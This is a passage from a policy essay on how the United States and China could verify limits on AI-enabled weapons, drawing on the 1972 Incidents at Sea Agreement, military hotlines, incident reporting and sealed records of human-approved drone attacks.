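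Governments also have to act on what the checks find. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington tends to avoid confronting cheats to protect the negotiating process. The Soviet biological weapons programme only partly fits this pattern, since American officials openly accused Moscow but the United States stayed in the treaty. Coe and Vaynman describe a less cynical reason for silence. A government that publishes its evidence may reveal how it was obtained, and so lose the ability to catch the next breach. An intelligence agency that learned of a secret drone mode from one Chinese engineer would have to choose between exposing the breach and protecting its source.

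### Rules for conduct: the Incidents at Sea Agreement

Some agreements avoid the inspection problem by regulating conduct that the other side can see. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft often harassed each other at close range. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

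The agreement requires captains to stay clear of the other navy's formations, signal their intentions, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Each government gives several days' warning of dangerous activities at sea. The navies also report collisions to each other and meet every year to review incidents. Inspectors never had to board a ship, because the crew affected by a violation could see it.

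Dangerous encounters became less common, and the two fleets mostly followed the rules in the Mediterranean during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. The yearly meetings continued in the early 1980s, when relations were very bad. The agreement did not stop deliberate confrontation, and in February 1988 Soviet warships intentionally bumped the *Yorktown* and *Caron* in the Black Sea in a dispute over the American ships' right to be there. The agreement also does not cover submerged submarines.

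Su and colleagues recommend the 1972 agreement, along with a 1989 Soviet-American agreement on dangerous military activities, as a model for limiting the behavior of AI-enabled forces rather than their design. A rule could forbid any uncrewed vessel to come within a set distance of a crewed warship or to point a weapon at it. The warship's crew could check this on radar without knowing whether a person or a program was steering. China and the United States have both accepted a voluntary 2014 code for unplanned encounters between ships, which they could extend to drones. The gap under water would matter more now than in 1972, because underwater drones may be able to follow the submarines that a state relies on for retaliation.

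This approach suits peacetime and the early days of a crisis, but would help little once the two navies started shooting at each other. It also works less well for software. A ship's crew can see a gun turning towards them, but a network administrator who sees strange traffic cannot tell whether it is a threat, a mistake or the work of a criminal.

### Hotlines between Washington and Beijing

The two countries have a poor record of talking during emergencies. On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island with its crew of 24. For hours, Chinese officials did not take the American ambassador's calls.

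In 2008 the two defence ministries agreed to set up a telephone link. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several sets of military talks, including those on safety at sea. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked at once to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing refused, saying later that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts that November, but by late 2024 the PLA was again refusing contact.

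The hotline has failed mostly because nobody in Beijing chose to answer it, which fits the Pentagon's view that China uses contact as a reward. A common Chinese objection is that safety arrangements make it less risky for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, which Beijing wants them to stop doing. Chinese officers may also lack the authority to say anything before their leaders have decided on a position. An AI incident might leave less time for that decision than a collision between aircraft did.

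Better equipment would not solve these problems, but the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* points out that governments already have suitable measures from decades of nuclear diplomacy, including hotlines, missile launch notifications and advance notice of major exercises. Routine notices may be more reliable than emergency calls, because an official can send one without considering what it means for relations between the two countries. An agreement could also require a reply within an hour, even if only to say that the government is investigating.

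Reporting AI incidents, as the two governments agreed to do in September, also involves the trade-off between transparency and security. A government that explained how its drone software had failed might show its rival how to make it fail again, so the reports are likely to be short. They could still be useful if governments described what the system did and confirmed that nobody had ordered it, without explaining why it went wrong.

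### Whether a message helps if nobody believes it

In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng. Milley later told the Senate that intelligence had suggested China feared an American attack, and that he had wanted to reassure Li. A general planning a surprise attack would have given the same reassurance. It is unclear how far Li believed Milley at the time.

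A bare denial is weak evidence that a rival has not crossed a red line. In the earlier invented example, a state put the probability that its rival had crossed at 0.2, and an alarm raised this to about 0.53, enough to make the state cross too. Suppose the state now calls the rival, which denies the charge. If the rival would deny it whether or not it was guilty, the estimate stays at 0.53. The call only gives the state time, which helps if its intelligence service can check the alarm in the meantime.

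A denial is useful when an innocent state can support it more easily than a guilty one can. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help the *Liberty*, an American ship that Israel had attacked. The Soviet navy had ships in the Mediterranean and could see whether the aircraft turned towards Egypt.

Sealed attack records could do the same for drones. Suppose an innocent state can produce a convincing record 90 percent of the time and a guilty one can fake one 20 percent of the time. If the rival produces a convincing record after an alarm, the chance that it has crossed the line falls from 0.53 to 0.2, and the first state keeps to the limit. If it cannot, the chance rises to 0.9. Imperfect records can still help, but they must be harder to fake than to keep. If jamming destroyed half of the honest records,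 a missing one would be much weaker evidence of a breach.

### Definitions and disclosure without a treaty

A record of human approval can't prove compliance until both sides agree on what counts as approval. Gubrud and Altmann ask whether an operator has to mark a target on the screen, or whether saying "go" is enough when the software has found only one group of possible targets. They want a commander to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment. Few armies would accept that requirement, because it would rule out most of the software that now proposes targets.

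An agreed definition could be looser than that of Su and colleagues and still be useful. They cite a 2024 UN report listing things that states think human operators should be able to do, such as limiting the area and duration of an attack, changing its objectives and switching the weapon off. Washington and Beijing could say which of these they require of their own forces. These statements would not reveal any software, and an analyst who knew that the other army let drones search an area for 20 minutes would not mistake such a search for a breach.

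Either government could also disclose more on its own. Altmann suggests that states could use sealed records before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes. The United States could deposit codes for its drone attacks with a neutral country and offer to open a file if China accused it of an autonomous attack. It could then answer a false accusation while keeping control of the files until it chose to open one, though it would learn nothing about Chinese drones in return. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote attacks.

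The offer would bind the United States only as far as it chose, so it would not satisfy anyone in Beijing who expects the Pentagon to remove human control in a major war. It would help most after a single ambiguous strike in a crisis, when an American president had a genuine record to show and Chinese leaders were still deciding how to respond. This would require placing the codes in the neutral country before the crisis and cutting Altmann's delay of several months to hours.
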